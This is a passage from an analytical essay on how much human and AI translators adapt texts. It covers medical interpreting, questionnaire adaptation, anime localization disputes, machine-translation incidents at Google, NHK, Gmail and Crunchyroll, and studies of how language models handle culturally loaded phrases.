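None of this shows that interpreters *should* mediate. Bolden's interpreters may have saved time, but a doctor who hears only a summary cannot know what the interpreter left out.

For *Errors in Medical Interpretation* (2003), Glenn Flores and colleagues recorded 13 visits by Spanish-speaking families to a children's clinic. Some visits used hospital interpreters, and others used whoever was available, including an 11-year-old sibling. The researchers counted 396 errors, about 31 per visit, and about half were omissions. They judged that 63% of the errors could have affected the child's care, including 77% of those made by improvised interpreters and 53% of those made by hospital interpreters.

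A defender of mediation could object that Flores and colleagues started from a conduit standard, which makes some helpful changes look like errors. That doesn't excuse their worst examples, in which one interpreter told a mother to put an oral antibiotic in her child's ears and another left out questions about drug allergies. But the sample is small and mixes lapses of skill with deliberate intervention, so we can't tell from it whether trained interpreters do harm when they mediate on purpose.

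Part of the disagreement comes from the different aims of courts and clinics. Korp Edwards (2012) says in *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III*, a post on NAJIT's blog, that court interpreting should bring a person with limited English as close as possible to the experience they would have without the language barrier. English-speaking defendants often find legal language confusing too, and nobody at their side explains it as they hear it. An interpreter who explained it would therefore do more than remove the language barrier. Korp Edwards wants interpreters to judge their choices by outcomes, but still considers explaining outside their role.

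In a clinic, the doctor and patient usually want the same thing, so both gain if someone mentions the fast. NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* therefore asks interpreters to consider the context and likely results of a decision "rather than being bound by strict rules". But this flexibility will make it harder for doctors and patients to predict what an interpreter will do.

The evidence supports interpreters raising possible misunderstandings openly with everyone present, rather than silently changing the translation to account for them. If an interpreter says that a patient's "yes" may be politeness, the patient can correct her if she is wrong. If she translates it as "no", neither the patient nor the doctor has a chance to correct her.

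### Translators and the client's purpose

Translators usually have more time than interpreters and can ask the client questions before delivering their work. AUSIT requires them to find out the purpose of a translation before they start, and to render the meaning and intention of the source text in keeping with that purpose. This is a moderate form of skopos theory, because translators are guided by the purpose but must still be complete and impartial.

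AUSIT also says that translators should use professional judgement to alert the client to wording that would jeopardize the text's purpose in the target culture. They should also point out ambiguities, factual mistakes and language they consider discriminatory. A translator who noticed that Thanksgiving would confuse staff in Osaka would therefore tell the head office. AUSIT makes an exception for translations that must reproduce the source exactly and carry a certificate saying so.

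### Adapting a medical questionnaire

Researchers who translate health questionnaires often change the content deliberately. The SF-36, a widely used questionnaire about general health, asks whether a person's health limits "walking more than a mile". The German version asks about more than one kilometre, a much shorter distance. A court interpreter could not make this change, but the questionnaire's translators can, because the question is meant to find out how well people can walk and Germans measure distance in kilometres.

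Dorcas Beaton and colleagues set out a standard procedure in *Guidelines for the Process of Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Self-Report Measures* (2000).

1. Two people translate the questionnaire independently into their own first language. One knows what it is meant to measure. The other does not, and preferably has no medical background, so is more likely to notice wording that ordinary patients would misunderstand.
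2. The two translators combine their versions into one and write a report on each disagreement and how they settled it.
3. Two other people, who have not seen the original, translate the combined version back into the source language to expose errors.
4. A committee of health professionals, language professionals, research methodologists and all the translators reviews everything and agrees on a version for testing. It records its reasons.
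5. Between 30 and 40 people from the intended group complete the questionnaire. Interviewers ask them what they thought each question meant and why they answered as they did.
6. The team submits its reports to the questionnaire's developers or a coordinating committee, who check that it followed the procedure.

Most deliberate changes happen in the fourth stage, when the committee checks for four kinds of equivalence. Semantic equivalence concerns the meaning of words, and idiomatic equivalence concerns expressions such as "feeling downhearted and blue". For experiential equivalence, the committee checks that people in the target culture do the activity a question asks about. For example, Beaton and colleagues say that if a question asks about eating with a fork and people in the target country use something else, the committee should replace it with a similar question. Conceptual equivalence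 concerns ideas that vary between cultures, such as whether "family" means parents and children or a much larger group.

Interviews with 40 people can reveal that a question is confusing, but they cannot show that it is equally difficult in both languages. If a committee replaces the fork with chopsticks, a patient with arthritis in China might report more difficulty than an equally disabled patient in France, because chopsticks may demand finer control. Researchers comparing the two countries would then find an apparent difference in health caused by the translation.

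The International Test Commission sets standards for psychological and educational tests. In the second edition of its *Guidelines for Translating and Adapting Tests* (2017), it asks for statistical evidence that an adapted test measures the same thing as the original and that the individual questions work the same way. One common method is to compare people who took different versions but have similar overall scores. If they answer a question very differently, the translation may have made it harder or easier. The Commission also tells test developers to get permission from the rights holder and to document every change along with the evidence for equivalence.

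Some stages may not be worth the effort. In a 2015 experiment on adapting a health education questionnaire, Jonathan Epstein and colleagues found that the expert committee added more than back-translation did. The whole procedure is also far too slow for an email. Translators and AI assistants could still easily borrow the second stage for everyday work, since a note of what changed and why takes very little time to write.

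### Transcreation

Transcreation allows greater changes than questionnaire adaptation but has much lighter checks, mainly the creative brief and the client's choice of version. Agencies commonly supply a literal back-translation and a short rationale with each version so that a client who cannot read the language has some basis for judging it.

For example, a back-translation of Haribo's Italian version would show the client that the slogan no longer mentions happy children. The client could reject that version or decide that the jingle matters more. The company whose message it is has then approved any change that remains.

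Client approval works well for slogans because the client is both the author and the user, and readers don't need an Italian slogan for a sweet to tell them what the German one says. But people rely on a questionnaire to measure their health, and researchers rely on it when they combine results from several countries. The publisher's approval doesn't ensure that a question is no harder in translation, so someone has to test the translated question. Approval is also not enough for factual claims in an advertisement, because a client can approve an attractive line about a medicine that isn't true.

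### Lessons for machine interpreting

Machine interpreting is live translation of speech by software. In *Bridging the Usability Gap*, Fantinuoli (2026) argues that developers have focused too much on textual accuracy and should learn from how human interpreters work. He imagines a business meeting in which a system gets the names and figures right but runs two turns behind and loses the hints that a decision is only tentative. The participants stop using it and switch to English.

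Fantinuoli takes a broad view of faithfulness, in which systems should preserve what the speaker means even if they must reformulate, omit or correct something. He notes that professional interpreters routinely adapt cultural references, silently correct slips of the tongue and tone down hostile remarks. But a California court interpreter must not correct a slip, and AUSIT's rule against softening applies to all its interpreters. These practices may be common at conferences, but a system designed to copy them in courts or clinics would break the rules there. He partly recognizes this, since he also wants systems to avoid "sanitizing or intensifying sensitive language" unless the context demands it.

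Fantinuoli claims that current systems "lack any principled mechanism for cultural mediation". They may translate the Italian idiom *in bocca al lupo*, literally "in the wolf's mouth", as "good luck", but he attributes this to patterns in their training data. In his view, they have no model of how far apart two cultures are, have no awareness of the audience's background, and cannot decide whether to translate literally, find an equivalent or explain. His paper is a theoretical argument and does not test any systems on these points.

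The claim fits a system that receives only sound and a choice of languages, but it is too strong for general models that can receive context. When Tenzer and colleagues had GPT-4.5 translate emails and told it that the reader was a Japanese supervisor, it changed its forms of address to suit, though emails allow more time than live speech. Fantinuoli himself suggests using language models as "controllable agents", with instructions on when to explain a reference or change register.

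Such instructions could supply much of the missing principle. California's rule on idioms is a procedure for choosing between an equivalent and a literal version, written in ordinary language that a model can read. Human interpreters also rely on knowing that they are in a courtroom, and on the rules they have learned for it, to decide how much to adapt.

Instructions cannot so easily supply judgement about what to leave unchanged. When its prompt explained Japanese business etiquette, GPT-4.5 added "my failure to check properly", which adapted the message to the reader but made the sender admit a fault. A live system would also need to notice misunderstandings as they happen. A fasting patient may not mention the fast when the doctor prescribes a pill, and a model that processes only the words might have no reason to raise it.

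Under Fantinuoli's sample instruction, a system with low confidence in what it heard would paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave the uncertain part out. In a clinic with a lay audience, it would lower the register and explain acronyms. He offers this only as an illustration, but it shows why the details matter, because a model that followed it could make a doctor sound unsure or leave out part of a prescription. Under NCIHC's 2005 standards, the interpreter would instead ask the doctor to repeat the statement or explain it more plainly, and make clear to everyone that the request came from the interpreter.

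## What have public disputes over localization been about?

Film and television audiences rarely see the instructions given to translators and aren't asked to approve changes, so they find changes by comparing versions. Streaming services let them switch between subtitles, a dub and the original soundtrack almost instantly, according to an article in The Conversation on *Squid Game*. The arguments that follow often mix several complaints. Viewers may object that a line has the wrong meaning, that the localizer added a political opinion, or that too much is missing, which can result from the limits of subtitling or dubbing. In late 2023, some anime fans proposed AI as a way to stop localizers from adding political opinions. Since then, several companies have run into trouble with their own machine translations.

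### Replaced references in *Pokémon* and *Roma*

In an early episode of the *Pokémon* cartoon, the characters eat onigiri, Japanese rice balls with a strip of seaweed. In the English dub of the late 1990s, one of the heroes, Brock, calls them jelly-filled doughnuts, although the pictures still show white triangles of rice. 4Kids Entertainment, which produced the dub, wanted cartoons that American children could follow without knowing anything about Japan. Fans have mocked the line ever since, and in some later episodes the company painted sandwiches over the rice balls.

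The doughnuts would count as a substitution in Pedersen's catalogue of subtitling options. Any snack would work for the plot, but viewers can see that the line is false. "Rice balls" would have been accurate and easy to understand, and even "snacks" would have avoided the contradiction.

Netflix made a similar misjudgement about adults. Alfonso Cuarón's film *Roma* (2018) is in Mexican Spanish and Mixtec, an indigenous Mexican language. Netflix subtitled both in European Spanish for viewers in Spain, who needed help with the Mixtec but could follow the Mexican Spanish. The subtitles changed *gansito*, a small chocolate-covered cake, to *ganchitos*, a cheese snack. Cuarón called the decision "parochial, ignorant and offensive to Spaniards themselves", according to The Conversation. The Mexican author Jordi Soler compared it to showing an American film in Britain with subtitles that change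 "washroom" to "loo". Netflix removed the subtitles.

In both cases the localizer underestimated the audience. 4Kids' mistake is easier to excuse, because many American seven-year-olds in the 1990s had never heard of onigiri. Netflix could have asked a few Spaniards what they understood. House wants translators to have this kind of evidence before they apply a cultural filter.

### *Evangelion* and an ambiguous word

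In June 2019 Netflix re-released *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, a Japanese series from the 1990s, with new English subtitles and a new dub. In a late episode, a boy named Kaworu tells another boy, Shinji, how he feels about him using the word *suki*, which can mean either "like" or "love". Kaworu says he loves Shinji in an older English version, but says he likes him in Netflix's.

Many fans had long understood the relationship as queer, and some accused Netflix of erasing that. The translator, Dan Kanemitsu, replied on Twitter that he tried to be faithful to the source material. He distinguished between characters who confess their love and characters whose affection the audience has to infer, and said that leaving room for interpretation makes a story exciting.

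Kanemitsu was right to want to preserve the ambiguity, but "like" does this only partly. The Japanese word covers both possibilities, while an English-speaking viewer hears the weaker of two words and may conclude that the stronger one doesn't apply. "I care about you" might have kept more of the ambiguity. The older translation errs in the other direction by choosing the stronger meaning.

Fans complained about the more cautious translation because they wanted the translator to commit to a reading they found in the scene as a whole. In later disputes over anime, by contrast, most of the anger was at localizers who had added something.

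### *Squid Game* and the limits of subtitling

When the Korean series *Squid Game* became a worldwide hit in 2021, the comedian Youngmi Mayer criticized its English text on Twitter and TikTok. She called the translation "botched" and wrote, "If you don't understand Korean you didn't really watch the same show."

Mayer's main example comes from a scene in which a loud, hard-up woman tries to persuade other players to let her join their team. In the English text Mayer was reading, the woman says, "I'm not a genius, but I still got it worked out." Mayer translated the Korean as "I am very smart, I just never got a chance to study." She argued that the change removed a point about class, which matters in a series about people deep in debt.

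Mayer had been reading the closed captions, which are meant for deaf viewers and in this case followed the English dub. The ordinary subtitles had "I never bothered to study, but I'm unbelievably smart", which is much closer to her version. She accepted that the subtitles were better, though still not good enough.

A dubbed line has to last as long as the original and fit the actor's gestures and lip movements, while subtitles have to be short because people speak faster than they read. Netflix allows two lines of up to 42 characters, on screen for no more than seven seconds. An article in The Conversation gives the example of a threat from the Spanish series *Money Heist* that uses *hostia*, the word for a communion wafer and also a swear word. The dub has "beat you so hard you don't know what day it is", and the subtitles have "I'll beat you senseless". Neither keeps the religious swearing,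 and the article argues that a good translator looks for what an English speaker would say in that situation.

The limits of subtitling don't justify the line Mayer disliked. Her own version has 52 characters and the caption has 48, and both fit easily into two lines. The dub may have been worded to match the actors' lip movements, but deaf viewers don't need captions that do this, and they got a poorer translation because of it.

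Mayer's correction is also an interpretation. The Korean line means roughly that the woman just hasn't studied, without giving a reason. Mayer's "never got a chance" implies that her circumstances stopped her, which suits the themes of the series. The subtitler's "never bothered" implies that she didn't try, which suits a character who brags. A translator could stay closer to the Korean with "I just never studied".

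### *Dragon Maid* and politics

The most famous political complaint concerns one exchange in the 2017 English dub of *Miss Kobayashi's Dragon Maid*, a comedy about dragons living among humans. A dragon named Lucoa, who usually wears very little, appears in more modest clothes after another dragon, Tohru, commented on her appearance. In the manga, the comic the series is based on, Lucoa says she "made sure to tone down the body exposure". Tohru replies, "It would be nice if you could change the body next time."

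In the dub, Lucoa says that "those pesky patriarchal societal demands were getting on my nerves", so she changed. Tohru answers, "Give it a week; they'll be begging you to change back." Fox Business' *AI replaces ‘woke’ TV translators who inserted liberal language into Japanese art*, a report largely sympathetic to the critics, compares the versions and notes that the Japanese cartoon and the official English manga both keep the original joke. Jamie Marchi, who wrote the dub script for the American anime distributor Funimation, made the change.

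Critics accused Marchi of feminist "virtue signaling". At a fan convention she told them to "deal with it", said she was a funny woman, and suggested that the complaints came from men who weren't getting sex. Later she said that lines always change when a script is translated, and that she had "a lot of flaps to fill", meaning a character's mouth movements.

Lip flaps limit the length and rhythm of a line, which explains why Marchi had to rewrite this one but not why she brought in patriarchy. Many other sentences would have fitted, including one about toning down the outfit. The new joke also reverses the old one. In the Japanese, Tohru teases Lucoa about her body, while in the dub the two of them make fun of other people's demands. That changes the content as well as the tone, so the critics had good grounds to say that the line wasn't in the original. This doesn't show that Marchi deceived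 anyone on purpose. Dub writers commonly rewrite jokes, much as copywriters do in transcreation, but viewers could learn that this one was new only by comparing versions.

Other examples in the same dispute vary a lot in seriousness. In the English subtitles of *My Life as Inukai-san's Dog*, the hero calls another character a "bimbo", which critics said had no basis in the Japanese. The translator, Katrina Leonoudakis, joked that it was some of her finest work and posted more slang she had added, including "yeeted". These changes mainly affect tone, whereas the publisher Seven Seas Entertainment changed a fact about a character when it turned a feminine male character in *I Think I Turned My Childhood Friend Into a Girl* into a transgender girl.

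Slang can even be the more faithful choice. Farris and Jones, in *What is the Anime Localization Controversy?*, a conversation published by Anime News Network, give the example of *gyaru*, fashionable young women with their own slang. If a *gyaru* talks like a newsreader in English, the translation has lost her register. Untrained listeners can't easily pick up such slang in the Japanese soundtrack, so the English has to convey it. They also mention *yabai*, slang that can express delight or disgust depending on the situation. The translator has to decide which one the speaker means, and English has plenty of slang for either.

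### The campaign to replace localizers with AI

On 21 December 2023, the X account of *The Ancient Magus' Bride* announced that the manga would return, with an English edition published at the same time as the Japanese. Mantra, a Japanese company, would use AI to translate it. The dispute over *Dragon Maid* was already several years old by then, and some fans welcomed AI as a way to get rid of localizers they distrusted. Asmongold, a YouTuber with more than two million subscribers, said that people who change meanings to suit an agenda are "not localizers; they're just liars".

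The case for AI goes roughly like this:

1. Some localizers have put their own opinions into scripts.
2. Viewers who know no Japanese depend on the localizer and usually can't tell where this has happened.
3. Translation software has no political opinions and nothing to gain by expressing any.
4. Its mistakes will therefore be accidents that don't favour one side.
5. A clumsy but neutral translation is better than a polished one that misrepresents the author.

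The first two steps are reasonable. *Dragon Maid* is an example of the first, and the second applies to anyone who relies on a translation. The fifth is a matter of taste. A fan who cares most about the author's views can sensibly accept some awkward English to get them.

Translators and critics first attacked the quality of machine translation. Leonoudakis, who had worked for Funimation and the games company Sega, called the use of AI "embarrassing" and said that companies wanted "a mediocre product for free" instead of paying a human. Farris and Jones wrote that machine translation "does not work". They cited the translator Jake Jung, who translated 192 bars of rap from the series *Ya Boy Kongming!* into English that rhymed and stayed on the beat, and they doubted that any language model could do the same. The objection to quality was the weakest reply even in early 2024, because it depended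 on software not improving, and software has improved a great deal since.

Their other objections don't depend on quality. Mantra's process still used human proofreaders and editors for the English *Magus' Bride*. Farris and Jones said the publisher aimed to limit the damage from piracy, and they suspected it wanted to pay people less. They had also seen a translator's account of a client who left for ChatGPT, then returned three months later to ask what it would cost to correct the AI's output. Fox Business presents the adoption of AI partly as a response to "woke" scripts, but its main example, the *Magus' Bride* announcement, involves no such complaint.

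Editors and publishers also change translations. Seven Seas removed sexual passages from its English editions of the novels *Classroom of the Elite* and *Mushoku Tensei*. The translator of *Mushoku Tensei* said that editors had made those changes. This happens outside anime too. The English version of Haruki Murakami's *The Wind-Up Bird Chronicle* has substantial cuts that the publisher asked for. Editors could still make such changes if a machine replaced the translator.

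In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russian Federation" from Ukrainian into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also changed "Russians" to "occupiers" and the name of the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, to "sad little horse". ITPro's *Google Translate glitch brands Russia "Mordor"* attributes the error to the way the software learned from common uses of words on the web. Scroll.in's *Google Translate interprets Russia as Mordor, claims it was a technical error* reports that some Ukrainians had used all three insults after Russia seized Crimea, and that Google said the errors had entered the service automatically.

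Google Translate's output reflected opinions about Russia because the software had learned from people who held them, and its mistakes all had the same political slant. Translation software can therefore be biased even though it has no motive. Max Maybury, co-owner of Ai-Product Reviews, raised this problem in a Fox Business interview, describing a fear that ideologically biased AI would tamper with the intent of Japanese texts.

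Defenders of machine translation could fairly argue that Google fixed the error quickly, that modern systems are far better, and that a company can correct one model more easily than hundreds of freelancers. But a machine's neutrality still has to be tested, and researchers have begun to do this by measuring political shifts in AI translations. Even a well-tested model has to choose an English word for *suki*, and fans who disagree about Kaworu will disagree about which choice is neutral.

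### ChatGPT on Crunchyroll

In late 2023, the anime streaming service Crunchyroll released *The Yuzuki Family's Four Sons* with English subtitles that had missing punctuation, garbled sentences and very literal phrasing. Many viewers assumed that a machine had produced them. Crunchyroll said that the series' licensor had supplied the subtitles. It withdrew the series and restored it about a week later with new ones. Some fans had wanted AI translation because they expected it to be more literal than human localizers, but viewers of this series complained about literal phrasing, among other things.

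Much clearer evidence came in July 2025, when a Bluesky user called Pixel noticed that the German subtitles of a new series, *Necronomico and the Cosmic Horror Show*, included a line beginning with "ChatGPT said". Somebody had evidently copied the text from ChatGPT and forgotten to delete the label. Viewers also criticized the English subtitles as sloppy, though these contained no such proof.

The A.V. Club's *Crunchyroll Responds To Criticism Over AI-Generated Subtitles* reports that a company spokesperson confirmed that AI had generated the subtitles, and said that an outside vendor had supplied them and had broken its contract by using AI. The label soon disappeared from the German version. A year earlier, Crunchyroll's chief executive, Rahul Purini, had said that the company had no plans to use generative AI in the "creative process".

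The label was plainly an error rather than an adaptation, but it was also the only clear sign viewers had of where the subtitles came from. If the vendor had deleted those two words, a German viewer might have noticed some awkward dialogue and blamed a hurried human translator. The label is not evidence of how accurate the rest of the translation was, since ChatGPT can produce a good line as easily as a bad one.

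### NHK and the Senkaku Islands

Japan administers the Senkaku Islands, a small uninhabited group that China also claims and calls the Diaoyu Islands. In February 2025, Japan's public broadcaster NHK carried an English-language news report about a US-Japan summit. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, but the automatic Chinese subtitles read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and "Japan controls the Diaoyu Islands".

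An NHK employee noticed that subtitles on an NHK report called the Senkaku Islands the Diaoyu Islands. The broadcaster blamed an automatic system that used Google's AI, and on the same day it shut down the whole subtitling service, which had run since 2020 and covered nine languages. NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the translations had proved unstable and that the service was not appropriate for NHK, but he called for the broadcaster to urgently develop its own AI translation system. AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025) reproduces a Japanese newspaper's account of these events.

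NHK treated the name "Diaoyu" as an error, but it looks more like an adaptation. It is the ordinary Chinese name for the islands, and a translator who wanted to sound natural to readers in Beijing would choose it. The software probably used it because Chinese texts do. But it was the wrong name for Japan's public broadcaster to use, because a Chinese name for disputed territory can read as support for China's claim. The phrase "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" offends both sides because it combines China's name for the islands with Japan's administrative address for them.

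A translation brief could have specified in one line which place names to use. Human translators at NHK would know its policy without a reminder, but a system that receives only the words of the broadcast cannot determine whose name to use. Only Chinese-speaking viewers who also understood English could compare the subtitles with the narration, which used "Senkaku".

Six months earlier, in August 2024, a contract announcer reading NHK's Chinese-language radio news had departed from the script and said that the islands were Chinese territory. He did it on purpose, which is what critics of human localizers fear, while the subtitling software's later error in the same direction was unintentional. The announcer's conduct was much worse, since he added a political statement. But in both cases NHK ended up using words it would never have approved, and someone who knew Chinese had to catch them.

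### Gmail's rewritten newsletters

In 2025 the German news portal t-online reported that Gmail had been changing the text of German emails, including newsletters. osna.fm's *Gmail Translation Errors Affect Users*, which summarizes the report in English, explains that Gmail's automatic language detection gave too much weight to English technical terms in the emails' underlying code. Gmail therefore mistook the German emails for English ones and automatically "translated" them into German.

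This explains the rudest example. *Ass* is German for an ace in cards, but software that treats the text as English will interpret it as the English word and may translate it as *Arsch*. Some other changes are harder to explain. The table gives English glosses of the wording, drawn from osna.fm and from *This AI bug turned 'ace up his sleeve'* (2025) in AI Sidequest, a newsletter by the language writer Mignon Fogarty.

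| In the German email | As Gmail displayed it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Trump had an "ace up his sleeve" | An "ass up his sleeve" | AI Sidequest |
| "Ukrainian position" | "American position" | AI Sidequest |
| "Israeli army" | "Russian army" | AI Sidequest |
| "Ukrainian troops" | "Russian troops" | osna.fm |
| A lot of travel these days | A lot of "ghostly activity" | AI Sidequest |
| Formal pronouns for the reader | Informal pronouns | AI Sidequest |

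All of these are errors. Nobody adapting a news item for German readers would attribute one country's army to another. A reader who saw only the informal pronouns might reasonably have thought the sender had decided to be friendlier, since some German companies do address customers that way, but here the pronouns came from the same fault.

Accounts of the episode differ on dates and other details. According to osna.fm, Google traced the fault to early June, while Fogarty says it was discovered in May 2024 and that a first fix in June failed. She adds that she knows little German and read t-online's article through Chrome's automatic translation. The trade magazine MultiLingual's *Gmail’s AI Translation Glitch Sparks Trust Concerns* says that Gmail altered emails without users' consent or awareness and that millions of users remained vulnerable. Google said that very few users were affected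 and that they had consented to the function.

Google's answer on consent is weak, because someone who turns on automatic translation agrees to have foreign messages translated, and a German who receives a German newsletter has no reason to expect any translation. The sender had not agreed to anything, yet readers would hold the sender responsible for the wording. Gmail also replaced the original text with the altered version, whereas viewers of *Roma* on Netflix could hear the original Spanish line while they read the reworded Spanish subtitle.

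Readers may have had a sign that the text was translated, but it was easy to miss. Google says in its help pages that a banner above a message offers to translate it when its language doesn't match the user's settings, and that users can turn off automatic translation for a language. In March 2025 a user called Ginza reported on a Mozilla forum, in *Bugs in Firefox (136.0.2 [64 bit])*, that a Gmail bug was rewriting received emails "without permission". Ginza later found that automatic translation was on, and turning it off solved the problem. This may have been a different fault from the German one, but it shows that a person can see altered text without realizing that it is a translation.

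Josef van Genabith, who heads research on language technology and multilingualism at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, called the case "rather a curiosity". He added that Google needs to be careful because a service with so many users could spread misinformation. An absurd phrase about ghosts was probably harmless to most readers, but a false report about whose troops were fighting is more serious because it reads like ordinary news.

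### Automatic translation on X

By 2026 X was automatically translating posts into the reader's language. In *Did Elon Musk Unite or Divide The World With Translated Twitter Posts*, an opinion piece for the Nigerian site YNaija, Adeyinka (2026) describes mixed results. People follow jokes and pop culture from other countries and find allies abroad in political arguments. They also read strangers' comments about their own ethnic group and join arguments that once reached only people who knew the language. Adeyinka blames the feature for more open bigotry and new stereotypes.

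Adeyinka thinks X's translations have become more accurate, and she complains instead about what people do once they can understand each other. She gives no example of a mistranslated post, so we can't say whether adaptation or error played any part in the quarrels she describes. But even an accurate translation can mislead. A joke between friends may depend on shared knowledge that new readers lack. A translator preparing it for strangers might explain it, but an automatic translation isn't adjusted for what they know.

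The change also removes a useful reminder. When people had to click a button to translate a post, they knew they were about to read a translation.

### Why noticed failures don't reveal how common failures are

Each machine failure became public because someone could notice it. Crunchyroll's German viewers saw a label that did not belong in the dialogue. NHK employed someone who could read the Chinese subtitles, and the senders of a German newsletter know what they wrote. A colleague in Osaka who reads a softened email from an American manager has no comparable way to notice the change, and neither does the manager.

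The number of failures that reach the news depends on how many texts a system translates, how often it goes wrong, and how likely somebody is to notice and complain. Suppose one system makes a ridiculous mistake in one text out of 100,000, and people notice every time. Another softens criticism in one text out of 20, and almost nobody notices. Over a million texts, the first system gets ten headlines for ten mistakes, while the second may get none despite altering 50,000 texts.

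Public disputes also tend to focus on changes that fit an existing quarrel. Farris and Jones complain that critics of anime localization keep returning to "the same seven examples" and ignore much funnier changes because those are useless in a culture war. Seven examples can prove that some localizers insert opinions, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of episodes that nobody has compared line by line. The Crunchyroll, NHK and Gmail cases are similarly limited as evidence against machines.

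To find out how often AI systems change a text, researchers have to choose the texts before anyone knows whether the translations contain a problem, and then check every translation, including the ones that look fine.

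## How much do AI translators adapt when nobody tells them to?

Several research teams have compared AI translations of novels, marketing emails and school mathematics problems with their sources line by line. Their findings seem to conflict, but the teams measured different things, and a single translation can be too free in one phrase and too literal in the next. In one study, models usually replaced Chinese imagery with something more familiar to Japanese readers. In another, models with no special instructions stayed close to the source. In a third, models copied the source's phrasing so closely that the translations sounded unnatural.

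### Chinese images in Japanese

*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) tested eight models on 500 short passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an eighteenth-century Chinese novel full of proverbs, food, ritual and etiquette. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, translated the passages into Japanese. Eight native speakers of Chinese and eight of Japanese, all students or professors specializing in the other country's language or culture, scored the translations out of five without knowing the source of each. The models averaged 3.64, while a published translation by Ito Sohei, who revised it over nearly fifty years, scored 4.27.

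Wang and Di also sorted the translations into four categories by strategy. Domestication includes replacing an image with a local one or with a general description. Foreignization includes literal translation and borrowed words. A mixed translation might keep the image and add a note. The fourth category covers omissions and free inventions. Every model used either pure domestication or pure foreignization in more than 80% of cases. Wang and Di give no separate percentage for domestication in their discussion, but describe a clear preference for it.

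In one passage, a character complains that somebody has become a "hot bun", meaning that everyone wants him. Ito kept the image and added in brackets that it means a popular person. None of the eight models kept it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini used a Japanese idiom that likens a person in demand to an octopus stretched out to dry, and five others called him popular or sought-after. Wang and Di count both solutions as domestication, though only the octopus idiom adds anything Japanese.

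The models were less consistent with other phrases. The table counts the translations that Wang and Di print for four of them.

| Chinese phrase, in English | Meaning | Models that kept the image or wording | Models that replaced or dropped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has become a hot bun | Everyone wants him | 0 | 8 |
| Even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice | Skill is useless without materials | 6 | 2 |
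| Baoyu is a tall lampstand that lights up others but not himself | He sees other people's faults but not his own | 6 | 2 |
| Praising three and commending four, hating five and cursing six | A lot of praise and a lot of cursing | 5 | 3 |

The models kept the Chinese image or wording in 17 of these 32 translations. Wang and Di picked the phrases to illustrate different problems, so the phrases are not a fair sample of the 500 passages, but they show how much the choice depends on the phrase. Keeping the wording can also be a mistake. The numbers in the last phrase only suggest abundance, yet some models wrote that the speakers were praising three people and cursing six.

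The strategy labels are less reliable than the quality scores. Wang and Di don't say who assigned the labels, how often two people would agree on them, or what prompt the models received. Gemini translated the proverb about porridge as "you can't do business without capital." This is domestication by the study's definitions, but Wang and Di discuss it as an example of failed foreignization.

Reasoning models, which work through a task in writing before they answer, domesticated more often than the others. This comparison is also weak. Only two pairs of models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, come close to isolating the effect of reasoning. The study also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash as a non-reasoning model but treats it as a reasoning one when discussing errors, and its list swaps the abbreviations of the two Alibaba models.

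### Default translations of novels

Yuan and colleagues found what looks like the opposite tendency. Their sentences come from novels such as *The Great Gatsby*, *Don Quixote* and *Anna Karenina*, and cover 12 directions between English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Models translated the sentences under three conditions:

- an ordinary request to translate;
- an instruction to preserve the meaning and avoid paraphrase, which the researchers call semantic translation;
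- an instruction to write something natural and culturally appropriate for the new readers, which they call communicative translation.

The researchers then used cosine similarity to score how alike the versions were. For most models, the ordinary translation was closer to the semantic version than to the communicative one.

A score for a whole sentence doesn't show how the model translated the dish or proverb in it. The result also depends on the two instructions. A request to preserve the meaning adds little to an ordinary request to translate, so it may have changed the translation less than a request to adapt did. The finding is good evidence that models adapt less freely by default than they can when a user asks them to, but it doesn't show that they leave cultural references alone.

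The study also scored how well the translations conveyed culture-specific items in context, on a scale of one to seven. Places and natural features averaged 5.03, institutions 4.88, social customs 4.58, and idioms and other symbolic language 4.39. The Red Chamber evaluators found nearly the same order, with objects and nature easiest and idioms and etiquette hardest.

An AI model, GPT-5-nano, assigned these scores. Two professional bilingual annotators per translation direction checked a sample. The model's rankings agreed only moderately with theirs, about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more reliable than it is, because the researchers first removed cases where the two annotators differed by more than two points.

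Yuan and colleagues tested five models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised their scores by 0.09 to 0.18 points, with the largest improvement in fidelity to the literal content and the smallest in naturalness. This is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning mainly pushed models towards domestication.

### Puns, idioms and holidays in marketing emails

Marketing emails are a better test of everyday use, because people do paste them into assistants. *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4, on five English emails adapted from real campaigns. The prompt was "Translate the following email for use in [language] in [country/region]." It specified where the readers lived but didn't ask for any adaptation. The study covered 15 combinations of language and region, such as Spanish in Mexico and Arabic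 in Egypt.

Five native speakers living in each place rated the translations as if the emails had arrived in their own inboxes. A score of 0 meant serious failures, 1 meant noticeable problems, 2 meant mostly good and 3 meant nearly perfect. Whole emails averaged 1.68. GPT-5 scored highest at 2.10, and Aya Expanse 8B, a much smaller model, scored lowest at 1.09. The raters also scored 25 selected words and phrases.

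| Type of phrase | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Holidays | Labor Day | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | Koozies (insulating sleeves for drinks) | 2.19 |
| Idioms | The cat's pajamas | 1.65 |
| Puns | Will you brie mine? | 1.45 |

The study's title comes from a cheese shop's Valentine's Day email. The email's line "Will you brie mine?" plays on "Will you be mine?", and models often translated it as "be my cheese". This keeps the reference to cheese but loses the pun and the romance. A human copywriter would probably look for a new joke about cheese or love in the target language, a practice called transcreation.

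Models also left some phrases in English, most often idioms. The averages exclude these phrases, so the 1.65 for idioms covers only those the models tried to translate. The researchers want to study when leaving the English is appropriate, as it might be for a brand that wants to sound American.

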